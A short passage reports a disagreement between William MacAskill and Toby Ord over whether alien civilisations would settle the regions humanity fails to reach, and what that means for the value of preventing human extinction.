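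The philosopher William MacAskill has said one could reasonably put the chance of aliens settling our region at 90% and expect their civilisation to be about as valuable as ours. Preventing human extinction would then mostly change how the galaxies are used, not whether anyone uses them. Ord replied that he thinks we are more likely to be alone in the affectable universe, in which case galaxies we fail to reach will stay empty.
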